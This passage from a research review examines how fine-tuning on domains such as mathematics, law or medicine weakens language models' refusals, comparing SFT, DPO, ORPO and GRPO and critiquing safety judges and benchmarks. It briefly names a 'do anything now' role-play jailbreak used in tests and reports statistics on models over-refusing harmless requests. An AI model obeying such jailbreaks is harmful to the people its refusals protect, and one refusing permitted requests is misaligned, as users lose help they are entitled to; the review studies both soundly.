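The choice of training objective could also affect how much safety a model loses during domain training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives. Three were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The fourth, KL-regularised fine-tuning, adds a KL penalty to the ordinary loss. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker before each prompt. The sixth, inoculation prompting, gives half the training prompts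 an instruction to misbehave, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when told to.

Vennemeyer and colleagues attacked each model with five prompts that try to get around refusals, such as one that tells the model to play a character who can "do anything now". With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective made little difference. They report that with 200,000 or more, attacks succeeded increasingly often after SFT and DPO, while ORPO, inoculation prompting and the KL penalty limited the increase.

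The averages across all training budgets give much weaker support. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Objective | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
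| KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

In engineering, law and cybersecurity, all six intervals overlap. Only mathematics shows clear differences, and there the KL penalty had the highest attack rate and SFT the second lowest. These averages contradict the paper's claim that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable, especially on questions with fixed answers. Including small budgets in the averages would hide some divergence at large ones, but it would not by itself put the KL penalty above SFT.

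ORPO's safety advantage in mathematics also came with less learning of the task. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems, and attacks on it succeeded 8.7% of the time. The inoculated model solved 73.5%, and attacks on it succeeded 9.3% of the time. A model that learns less of the task may lose less safety simply because it changes less.

The training data for DPO and ORPO included unsafe responses marked as rejected, which were absent from the SFT data. Any advantage over SFT could therefore come from those examples rather than from the loss. Comparing ORPO with DPO is fairer, since both used them. ORPO scored 2.3 points higher in mathematics, and the two were within 0.6 points of each other elsewhere. This is slight evidence that keeping an SFT term, as ORPO does, helps.

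The paper's formulas leave some doubt about what the researchers ran. The DPO formula omits the reference model, and the KL penalty formula has a minus sign that would reward the model for moving away from the reference. Both may be misprints or shorthand.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with statements expressing narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic traits. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more, while those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty hardly changed. The KL penalty seems to have preserved these answers without making the model harder to attack. Scores for truthfulness and toxic language stayed mostly stable under every objective, so agreement with these statements may not be a good guide to how a model treats its users.

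### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just written, which researchers call on-policy data. SFT and DPO usually use answers from other sources. In 2025, several groups reported that on-policy training damages a model's other abilities much less.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT and GRPO separately to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, including truthfulness and following instructions. The SFT models did not improve on the new task without losing some of these abilities.

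Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in prose 30% of the time and correctly as a list 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can remove the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in the same proportion, giving 75% prose and 25% lists. SFT on examples that are all lists pushes the model towards 100% lists. Both models would always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges on the correct solution closest to the starting model.

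*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model that outputs one token. SFT disturbed what the model had already learned even when every example was correct, because it fitted the style of the examples as well as their meaning. This may help explain why rewriting harmless answers as lists did so much damage to Llama's refusals in the experiment by He and colleagues.

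Training against wrong answers does not seem to protect a model from forgetting. To separate its effect from that of where the answers come from, Shenfeld and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without penalties for wrong answers, and trained another model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares right and wrong answers from outside the model. The reinforcement learning still caused little forgetting, and SimPO caused about as much as SFT. DPO's use of rejected answers is therefore a poor reason to expect it to preserve good behaviour.

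Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause little forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would already produce. In a small experiment on recognising odd and even digits, researchers calculated which correct labels required the least change from the original model. A model trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with larger models and includes two safety tests among its measures of what a model could lose. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows the gain on the training task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

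| Model | Task in training | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
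| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved instruction following more than preference-based training did, so comparing their average drops is not quite fair to SFT. On knowledge questions, however, the two methods produced similar gains, and only SFT did damage. The average drop combines safety with other skills, so it does not show how many refusals the models lost.

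This result surprised the researchers, because the usual theory predicts the opposite. Both methods move the model π_θ towards an ideal model π*, but SFT lowers KL(π* ‖ π_θ) and reinforcement learning lowers KL(π_θ ‖ π*). SFT penalises the model for missing any response that the ideal model would give, so it should preserve old behaviour. Chen and colleagues examined this using bell curves to represent old and new behaviour. A model with a single curve had to move it to reach the new behaviour, and SFT did forget slightly less. With two curves, reinforcement learning used one for the new behaviour and left the other in place, while SFT also took probability from the old curve. Language models have many kinds of behaviour, so they are probably closer to the two-curve case.

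A developer may not need full reinforcement learning to limit forgetting. SFT on the model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting when the researchers collected the answers once, before training, but little or none when they collected new ones before each pass through the data.

The groups disagree about the role of KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found that divergence was not always a good predictor of forgetting. They also removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw little extra forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports a link between divergence and forgetting of behaviour. After fine-tuning on school mathematics,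 models that had moved further from their starting point scored lower on safety and helpfulness, and larger models lost less.

### Refusals after reinforcement learning

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared how Qwen models responded to harmful requests before and after training on mathematics or code. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

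The average makes reinforcement learning look a little better than it was. Much of the fall came from a mathematics model that had little safety to lose, since it already gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the requests in the largest test. The ordinary assistants mostly got slightly worse on that test. After mathematics training, harmful responses rose from 14.3% to 17.1% for one 7-billion-parameter assistant and from 9.9% to 15.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Two SFT models built from the same 32-billion-parameter assistant did much worse, at 27.5% and 50.3%, but other groups had trained both on their own data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

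Cho and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if task success and safety are statistically independent for every prompt. The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on mathematics could affect its answer to a request about weapons.

Models forget more during longer training on several fields. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions and financial charts. With SFT, average accuracy fell from 62.8%, measured straight after each task, to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, so the model forgot about half as much with reinforcement learning as with SFT. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies used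 older tasks, which the models may have seen in pretraining and so retained more easily.

They also explain that a KL penalty may fail to prevent forgetting because it usually measures change on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on change on prompts from earlier tasks. These changes agree only if the tasks are similar. In their tests across three model sizes, the usual penalty reduced learning and did not reliably improve final accuracy. The same argument applies to refusals, since hardly any booking or billing questions resemble requests for help with a crime.

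A model can forget even during a single run of reinforcement learning on one dataset. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group, so once all the answers to a prompt are correct, the model learns nothing from that prompt and nothing maintains the skill. To test how this shift in what the model learns from affects forgetting, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. They then measured how far the final success rate on each problem fell below its peak. For a Llama model learning to program, the average drop was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced the forgetting. If refusals behave the same way, a model that already refuses every harmful prompt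 in its training set would get no further practice from them.

### What examples and comparisons can each fix

An experiment in Hausa, a West African language, seems to show a neat division of labour. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained a Qwen assistant with SFT and then DPO, using translated safety data. Every version refused all 500 harmful requests, so the differences lie in how it refused and in how it treated 200 harmless ones. Gemini judged the responses. Refusal quality runs from 0 to 1, and both trained versions here used 3,000 examples that people had corrected:

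| Version | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.6 | 25.6 | 0.02 |
| After SFT | 40.5 | 18.0 | 0.24 |
| After SFT and DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 0.02 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse in fluent Hausa and DPO taught it when to refuse. SFT clearly improved the wording but also made the model refuse far too often. The evidence about DPO is less clear because the final model was almost identical to the original on all three measures. DPO may have largely undone the SFT instead of teaching the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

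Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations improved SFT on every measure but did not reduce unnecessary refusals after DPO. The researchers attribute this to pairs in which both responses were safe. Such pairs still contain a good answer for SFT to copy, but they give DPO little information about when to refuse and when to help.

In principle, comparisons are best suited to correcting faults in otherwise good answers. A model might sometimes tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance and sometimes agree with him that his dinner is to blame. Training on another example of good advice makes that advice more likely, but comparing the two answers also identifies the agreement as the mistake. Comparisons suit unnecessary refusals for the same reason, because a developer can pair a refusal of a harmless question with a helpful answer to it. SFT can also teach a model which questions to refuse,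 but only if its examples include enough harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

Demonstrations work better for behaviour that the model rarely or never produces. Suppose only one in 1,000 of its answers includes a question about other symptoms. If GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt, the chance that any of them includes such a question is about 0.8%, so the reward will rarely have one to reinforce. In DPO, the preferred answer can include the question, but training can reduce the loss without making that answer more likely. Training on a few demonstrations raises its probability directly. Similarly, rewarding correctness can make a correct dose more frequent if the model sometimes gives it, but cannot supply a dose that never appears in its answers.

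A developer can often tell which kind of data a model needs by asking it the same question a few dozen times. If some of the answers are good, training on comparisons or rewards can make them more common. If none are good, someone first has to write good answers for the model to train on.

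## Whether the measured losses of safety are real

Most of the evidence that domain training weakens good behaviour comes from automated tests. One program sends harmful requests to the original model and the adapted one, and another judges the answers. Errors in judging can look like changes in the model, as when Paramkusham's scoring program missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. Several groups have since examined how much of the reported loss comes from the way researchers measure it.

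### Conflicting results from different tests

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed the safety of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones and open models adapted under controlled conditions. They found large changes after fine-tuning, but many models improved on some tests and got worse on others.

These contradictions could mean that the tests are unreliable, or that they measure different things and fine-tuning improved one kind of behaviour while damaging another.

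Safety tests differ in their mix of topics. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 complied with 8% of requests about trafficking and 93% of requests about surveillance. At those rates, it would comply with 29% of requests on a test with three trafficking requests for every surveillance request, and 72% on a test with the opposite mix. If fine-tuning then changed only the answers about surveillance, the measured change would be three times as large on the second test as on the first.

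In the SafeTune case study of a medical assistant, the refusal rate fell by 29.5 points on HarmBench but by only 14.5 on AdvBench.

One test can also show a model becoming safer while another shows it becoming less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four assistants of one to eight billion parameters on harmless data, then sent them 1,840 harmful requests from four sets. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent.

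The measured loss of safety also depends on whether the judge checks if a model complied with a request or if its answer is harmful. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for political insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner. A fine-tuned Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both kinds of judge on the smallest Llama model, its compliance often rose during training while its rate of harmful answers fell.

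Even judges with similar purposes disagree about many answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three of them on models that look up documents before answering. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for one pair of judges and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. If two judges each label half the answers unsafe, a kappa of 0.47 means that they agree on about 74% of all the answers. The judges' labels still showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many answers. Their disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain a 30-point fall in refusals, but it could easily reverse a difference of two or three points.

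### Incoherent answers

A judge model can also misclassify a broken answer as harmful. One of the datasets Vishnubhotla and colleagues used was ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. After learning this format, some models also answered harmful requests with a single character. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these answers unsafe, although an answer such as "C" gives no help with a harmful request.

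The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful. For each task, it uses the version of the model that was most accurate at that task:

| Starting model | Before | School mathematics | Science with written reasoning | True-or-false reading questions | Science with one-letter answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
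| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

The two largest increases, both in Qwen models trained to give one-letter answers, are therefore unreliable. Qwen3 4B's apparent improvement after training on true-or-false questions is also suspect, because that format is almost as restrictive. Without the one-letter task and Qwen3 4B, nine results remain. Seven are increases, but only one is larger than three points.

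A model can also look safer because it has stopped working properly. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small assistants on 1,000 harmless instructions in each of nine languages. After training in Hindi, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, complied with 36.5% of harmful requests in English, down from 83.2%. But fine-tuned versions of this model also complied with fewer harmless requests, and the researchers suspect that the models' general quality had declined.

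Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking for broken answers with perplexity, which measures how improbable a separate language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(y_t | y_<t))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the separate model assigns to each token. Higher values of the measure suggest less coherent text. Another suggestion is to rewrite the harmful requests in the format of the training task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions has to choose between safe and harmful options.

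Incoherence is much less likely to explain losses of safety in models trained on everyday instructions or medical consultations, because these models learn to answer in full sentences.

### Setting a capability target

Researchers who fine-tune a model must choose how large each training step is, how many passes to make through the data and which weights to change. Two groups can use the same model and data and still report different losses of safety because one took larger steps or made more passes.

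The point at which training stops can alone make a large difference to the measured loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes through the training data and then decreased, and that the final pass usually gave the best accuracy. The SafeTune experiments used a single pass, so they may have measured some models when they were close to their least safe. But Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising over five passes, so more training does not reliably restore safety.

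Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing training settings by how well the model performs its intended task. Researchers can then compare the safety of models that have learned about equally well, which are the models a developer would be likely to use. Such comparisons are particularly important for methods that claim to protect safety, since a model may lose less of its safety simply because it has learned less of the task.

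They demonstrated this with SafeLoRA, which edits a LoRA adapter after training. If part of the adapter's change differs too much from the direction in which assistant training originally moved the weights, SafeLoRA keeps only the portion along that direction. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics:

| Version | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
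| Starting model | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 |

The safest SafeLoRA version gained less than four points in mathematics, compared with almost 23 for ordinary LoRA, so it would be a poor choice for a mathematics model. Another SafeLoRA version, with nearly the same accuracy as ordinary LoRA, gave less than half as many harmful answers. On science questions with written reasoning, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than ordinary LoRA (69.9% against 74.1%) and gave harmful answers more often (6.7% against 3.6%).

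A capability target works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, and is harder to set for medical consultations or customer support. Some of the 23-point gain may come from learning the expected format, as with the car-repair exam. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in format may have led them to underestimate some models' performance.

### Variation between runs

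Most of the before-and-after comparisons used one training run per model. To find out how much chance affects the results, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the general instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which determines, for instance, the order of the examples. They tested every version on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

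In the most extreme case, two runs with identical settings produced Llama models that complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user on one attempt and produced racist abuse on another. Results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for their starting models.

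Chance does not explain the loss, however, because compliance with harmful requests rose substantially for both models, with both datasets and every seed. The paper describes the starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If the researchers used those, their results are weaker evidence about finished assistants.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it then complied with harmful requests less often. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after fine-tuning. The result therefore shows what happens when a developer uses the service, but not the effect of the training data alone.

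### Whether the loss is general damage

Fine-tuning might instead damage the model as a whole, with refusals just one of the things that get worse. The loss of safety would then be real, but it wouldn't show that good behaviour is especially fragile.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested this with Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual assistant with 3.35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds, then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language. A guard model, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe, flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers as unsafe, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning. The rate for English answers did not clearly change. The model's score for following ordinary instructions also fell, from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7, so general damage to the model was a plausible explanation for the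 Korean increase.

The researchers first checked whether any weight change of the same size would have this effect. They made two random updates, each matching the size of the real one in every part of the network. The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose by 0.3 points with one and fell by 0.3 points with the other, but rose by 14.1 points with the real update from the same seed. The size of the change therefore can't explain the loss. The random updates are less informative about damage in general, because they may miss the weights that matter for most skills, whereas training changes weights that affect what the model writes.

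A second experiment addressed this by training the model to summarise news articles in one sentence. Its summaries gained 8.2 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of reference summaries. The share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the guard flagged still rose by 4.5 percentage points. A model can therefore improve at its task while its measured safety gets worse. But this model's general instruction-following score also fell by 0.45 points, and part of the ROUGE-L gain came from writing shorter summaries, so the experiment does not completely separate a loss of safety from other damage.

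The researchers also applied only a quarter of the original update. The share of Korean answers flagged by the guard rose by 4.0 points, and the general score did not clearly fall. But the increase in flagged answers was no longer clear after they adjusted for a change in how the guard labelled answers to harmless requests.

Other experiments suggest that refusals are more fragile than many skills. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 initially resisted every attack. After all their weights were trained on just 100 Alpaca examples, attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against one and 85.7% against the other. Two other trained abilities, including answering science questions, declined much less.

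Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuning process itself caused the loss of safety. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. Training on these answers reduced safety far less than training on the originals, so the content or style of the original answers probably caused most of the loss. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own answers.

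### How far to trust a guard model

To check the guard's labels, Nikkumbh and colleagues had native Korean speakers read answers without knowing whether they came from the original or the fine-tuned model. Three readers from outside the team found that the share of unsafe answers rose by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points after fine-tuning, compared with 14.1 according to the guard's labels. One of the researchers also read two sets of answers and found small increases that could have been due to chance.

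Readers disagreed about how many answers were unsafe, but much less about how much that number rose after fine-tuning. On the same 150 requests, one reader marked 26 of the original model's answers unsafe and 52 of the fine-tuned model's, an increase of 26. Another marked 12 and 39, an increase of 27.

The guard may have exaggerated the change because it reacted partly to the fine-tuned model's style. It also flagged 5.5 points more of that model's Korean answers to harmless requests. Subtracting this gives a rough correction:

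12.7 − 5.5 = 7.2 points

Here 12.7 is the increase for harmful requests, averaged over the three seeds. The corrected increase is 57% of the original, within the range of about 40% to 75% that the three outside readers found. The correction is still crude, because the harmless requests were meant to resemble harmful ones and no person read the answers, so some of the guard's extra flags may have been justified.

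Results were less clear for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The guard flagged 40.3% of its answers in Korean as unsafe, up from 19.2%, but it also flagged 13.1 percentage points more of the answers to harmless requests. Two of four readers found a clear increase in unsafe answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues call this increase likely but not established. For Tiny Aya, they conclude that the guard detected a real loss of safety but overestimated its size.

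This conclusion comes mainly from one guard and one model, so it does not justify cutting every other reported loss by the same proportion, especially since other researchers used different judges. A large reported loss is still worth investigating, but developers should have people read some of the answers before relying on the exact figure.

### Languages and general knowledge scores

A test can also underestimate the loss, particularly if it covers only English. Hawkins and colleagues tested 357 models, including their starting models and extra runs with different settings, on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of each model's training data. After training in Hindi, a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant complied with more harmful requests in English (from 34.5% to 50.5%) but fewer in Hindi (from 23.0% to 13.7%).

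Training Gemma 3 4B in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with harmful requests in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, an increase that testing only in English would have missed. Models often complied less in languages other than English before training, so some increases may reflect a better ability to answer in the language as well as weaker refusals.

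The language of the training data does not reliably predict which languages will show the loss. When Nikkumbh and colleagues removed all the Korean examples, the guard still flagged about 18% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers. It also flagged more answers in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which were not in the training data, though nobody had checked the guard's accuracy in those languages.

Hawkins and colleagues also compared changes in harmful compliance with changes in scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge. Compliance and knowledge both tended to rise in Gemma 3 1B, whereas in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, compliance rose as knowledge fell. In three of the other models, compliance generally fell while knowledge rose or stayed the same. A developer therefore can't infer from a stable knowledge score that refusals are intact. The training data consisted of general instructions,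 so these results don't show what happens when a model learns a specialised field.

### What a before-and-after test needs

A developer should test the adapted model that users will receive and the exact model it was adapted from, using the same requests and settings. The test should also measure performance in the target domain, ideally against a goal set in advance. Otherwise, a model that has learned almost nothing from the adaptation may be mistaken for one that was adapted safely.

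Using the same requests for both models makes it easier to tell a real change from chance. Let b be the number of requests that only the starting model refused, c the number that only the adapted model refused, and n the total. The fall in the refusal rate and its approximate standard error are

fall = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 harmful requests before and after adaptation, and the adapted model answers 20 that the original refused and refuses 8 that the original answered. The refusal rate fell by 6 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. This interval accounts for chance in which requests were chosen, but not for variation between training runs. To measure that variation, the developer needs to train the model several times with different seeds, and should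 also sample several responses to each request at the settings users will have.

The harmful requests should come from more than one benchmark, include some from the model's own field, and cover every language in which people will use it. Judging both whether the model complied and whether its answer was harmful gives more information than judging only one. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should read a sample, including some answers where the automatic judge's verdict changed and some where it didn't. They will also notice broken answers that were wrongly classed as harmful.

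Harmless requests are just as necessary, because they show whether the judge has started to react to the adapted model's style and whether the model refuses too often. Tiny Aya refused 9.6% of harmless English requests that resembled harmful ones before ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% to 7.2% afterwards, so its greater willingness to answer was partly an improvement for users. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added repeated examples of the model's own refusals to the training data, the guard flagged only 6.2% to 8.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, but the model refused 13.2% to 15.2% of the harmless English requests.

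## Whether knowledge and good behaviour can be gained together

Domain training can add knowledge and weaken refusals in the same run, but this does not prove that the added knowledge weakens the refusals. If the training procedure is the cause, a different procedure should let a model learn as much while weakening its refusals less. Researchers have tried changing the training settings, the data and the weights after training.

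### Smaller training steps

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that many reports of damage come partly from setting the learning rate too high.

Researchers trained three assistants, each with three to four billion parameters, on about 10,000 medical calculations. Each example contained a patient note, a request such as working out the patient's stroke risk score, and a worked answer. They kept the version of each model that did best on the calculations, as a developer would, then tested that version on following instructions, school mathematics and programming.

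With a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on the medical task and 38.1% on the general tests. With a fifth of that rate, they averaged 53.4% and 69.2%. The lower rate therefore preserved 31 points of general ability at the expense of 2.4 points of medical accuracy. The Gemma model did slightly better on the medical task at the lower rate.

The researchers also derived an upper limit on the general loss for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

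general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the limit allows some damage at any learning rate. This fits the experiments, in which small steps did not always prevent the loss completely.

### Giving unlikely words less weight

Ordinary SFT concentrates on tokens that the model finds unlikely, and Lin and colleagues suspected that these cause much of the damage. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by

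w = p^(1/τ)

p is the probability the model currently gives to the token, and τ is a typical token loss in the current batch of examples. If τ is 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 has weight 0.81, and one with probability 0.1 has weight 0.01. The unlikely token adds about a quarter as much to the loss as the likely one, instead of about 22 times as much. A minimum weight keeps any token from dropping out, and a token's weight grows as training raises its probability.

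The table gives average scores for the three models, with medical accuracy first and general ability second. Model averaging takes a weighted average of a model's weights from before and after training.

| Method | Smaller learning rate (%) | Larger learning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |
| Model averaging | 19.8 / 72.7 | 40.1 / 64.4 |
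| LoRA | 18.1 / 49.0 | 26.6 / 48.3 |

TALR helps at the larger learning rate, but a developer would usually do better to lower the rate and use ordinary SFT, which keeps 19 more points of general ability and loses less than one point of medical accuracy. The LoRA results are a poor test of LoRA, because adapters normally need much higher learning rates. Other researchers have trained adapters at rates at least 20 times higher than the larger one here.

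Ignoring unlikely tokens can also discard medical knowledge. A model loses little by ignoring tokens that are unlikely because the example's style is unfamiliar, but some are unlikely because of their medical content. In one training example, the model gave a low probability to the conversion factor for an opioid dose, which is the kind of fact a medical model ought to learn.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to separate a clash with existing knowledge from a gap in it, using the entropy of the model's prediction:

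H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every possible next token. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1%. If the model gives the other 99% to a single alternative, the entropy H is about 0.06, and the example contradicts a confident prediction. If the model spreads its prediction evenly over 100 tokens, H is 4.6, and the prediction is uncertain. The method reduces the weight of tokens with low entropy. In a preliminary test, leaving out the tokens that were lowest in both entropy and probability prevented much of the general damage.

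The general scores in the learning-rate experiments cover instructions, mathematics and code, but a model can keep all three while its refusals weaken. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) links the learning rate to safety more directly. It identifies ordinary examples that do unusual damage to refusals, and reports that harmful answers increased to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded 0.00005. It suggests a lower rate as a simple defence. That threshold is ten times the rate that ruined general ability in the medical experiments, so the two results do not give a developer one safe number. Lowering the rate is still a sensible first step because it takes almost no effort to try. So is saving copies during training, in case an earlier one behaves better.

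### Mixing in safety examples

A developer can add refusals to domain data that contains none. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaMA base models on 20,000 general instructions and 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5. When trained without the safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

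Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the data, were enough to make the answers much less harmful. Scores on three general tests changed by less than a point. With 2,000 examples, however, the model was too cautious with more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

The form of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples phrased as commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") protected the model against harmful commands better than examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?"). Even the model with no safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the claim when told to. By the Codex paper's test, this behaviour looks more like misalignment than incompetence, and it helps explain why so few examples had such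 a large effect.

These models had no refusal behaviour at the start, so the experiment shows how to add good behaviour, which is easier to demonstrate than preserving it. The Tiny Aya experiment, which began with a finished assistant, found the same trade-off between harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

### Choosing which examples to train on

A developer with a large collection of domain examples can also leave out the ones most likely to disturb other behaviour. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, turned this into an optimisation problem. The developer supplies a small set of target questions and a set of reference prompts on which the model's answers should stay the same. The method then looks for the change in weights, Δθ, that

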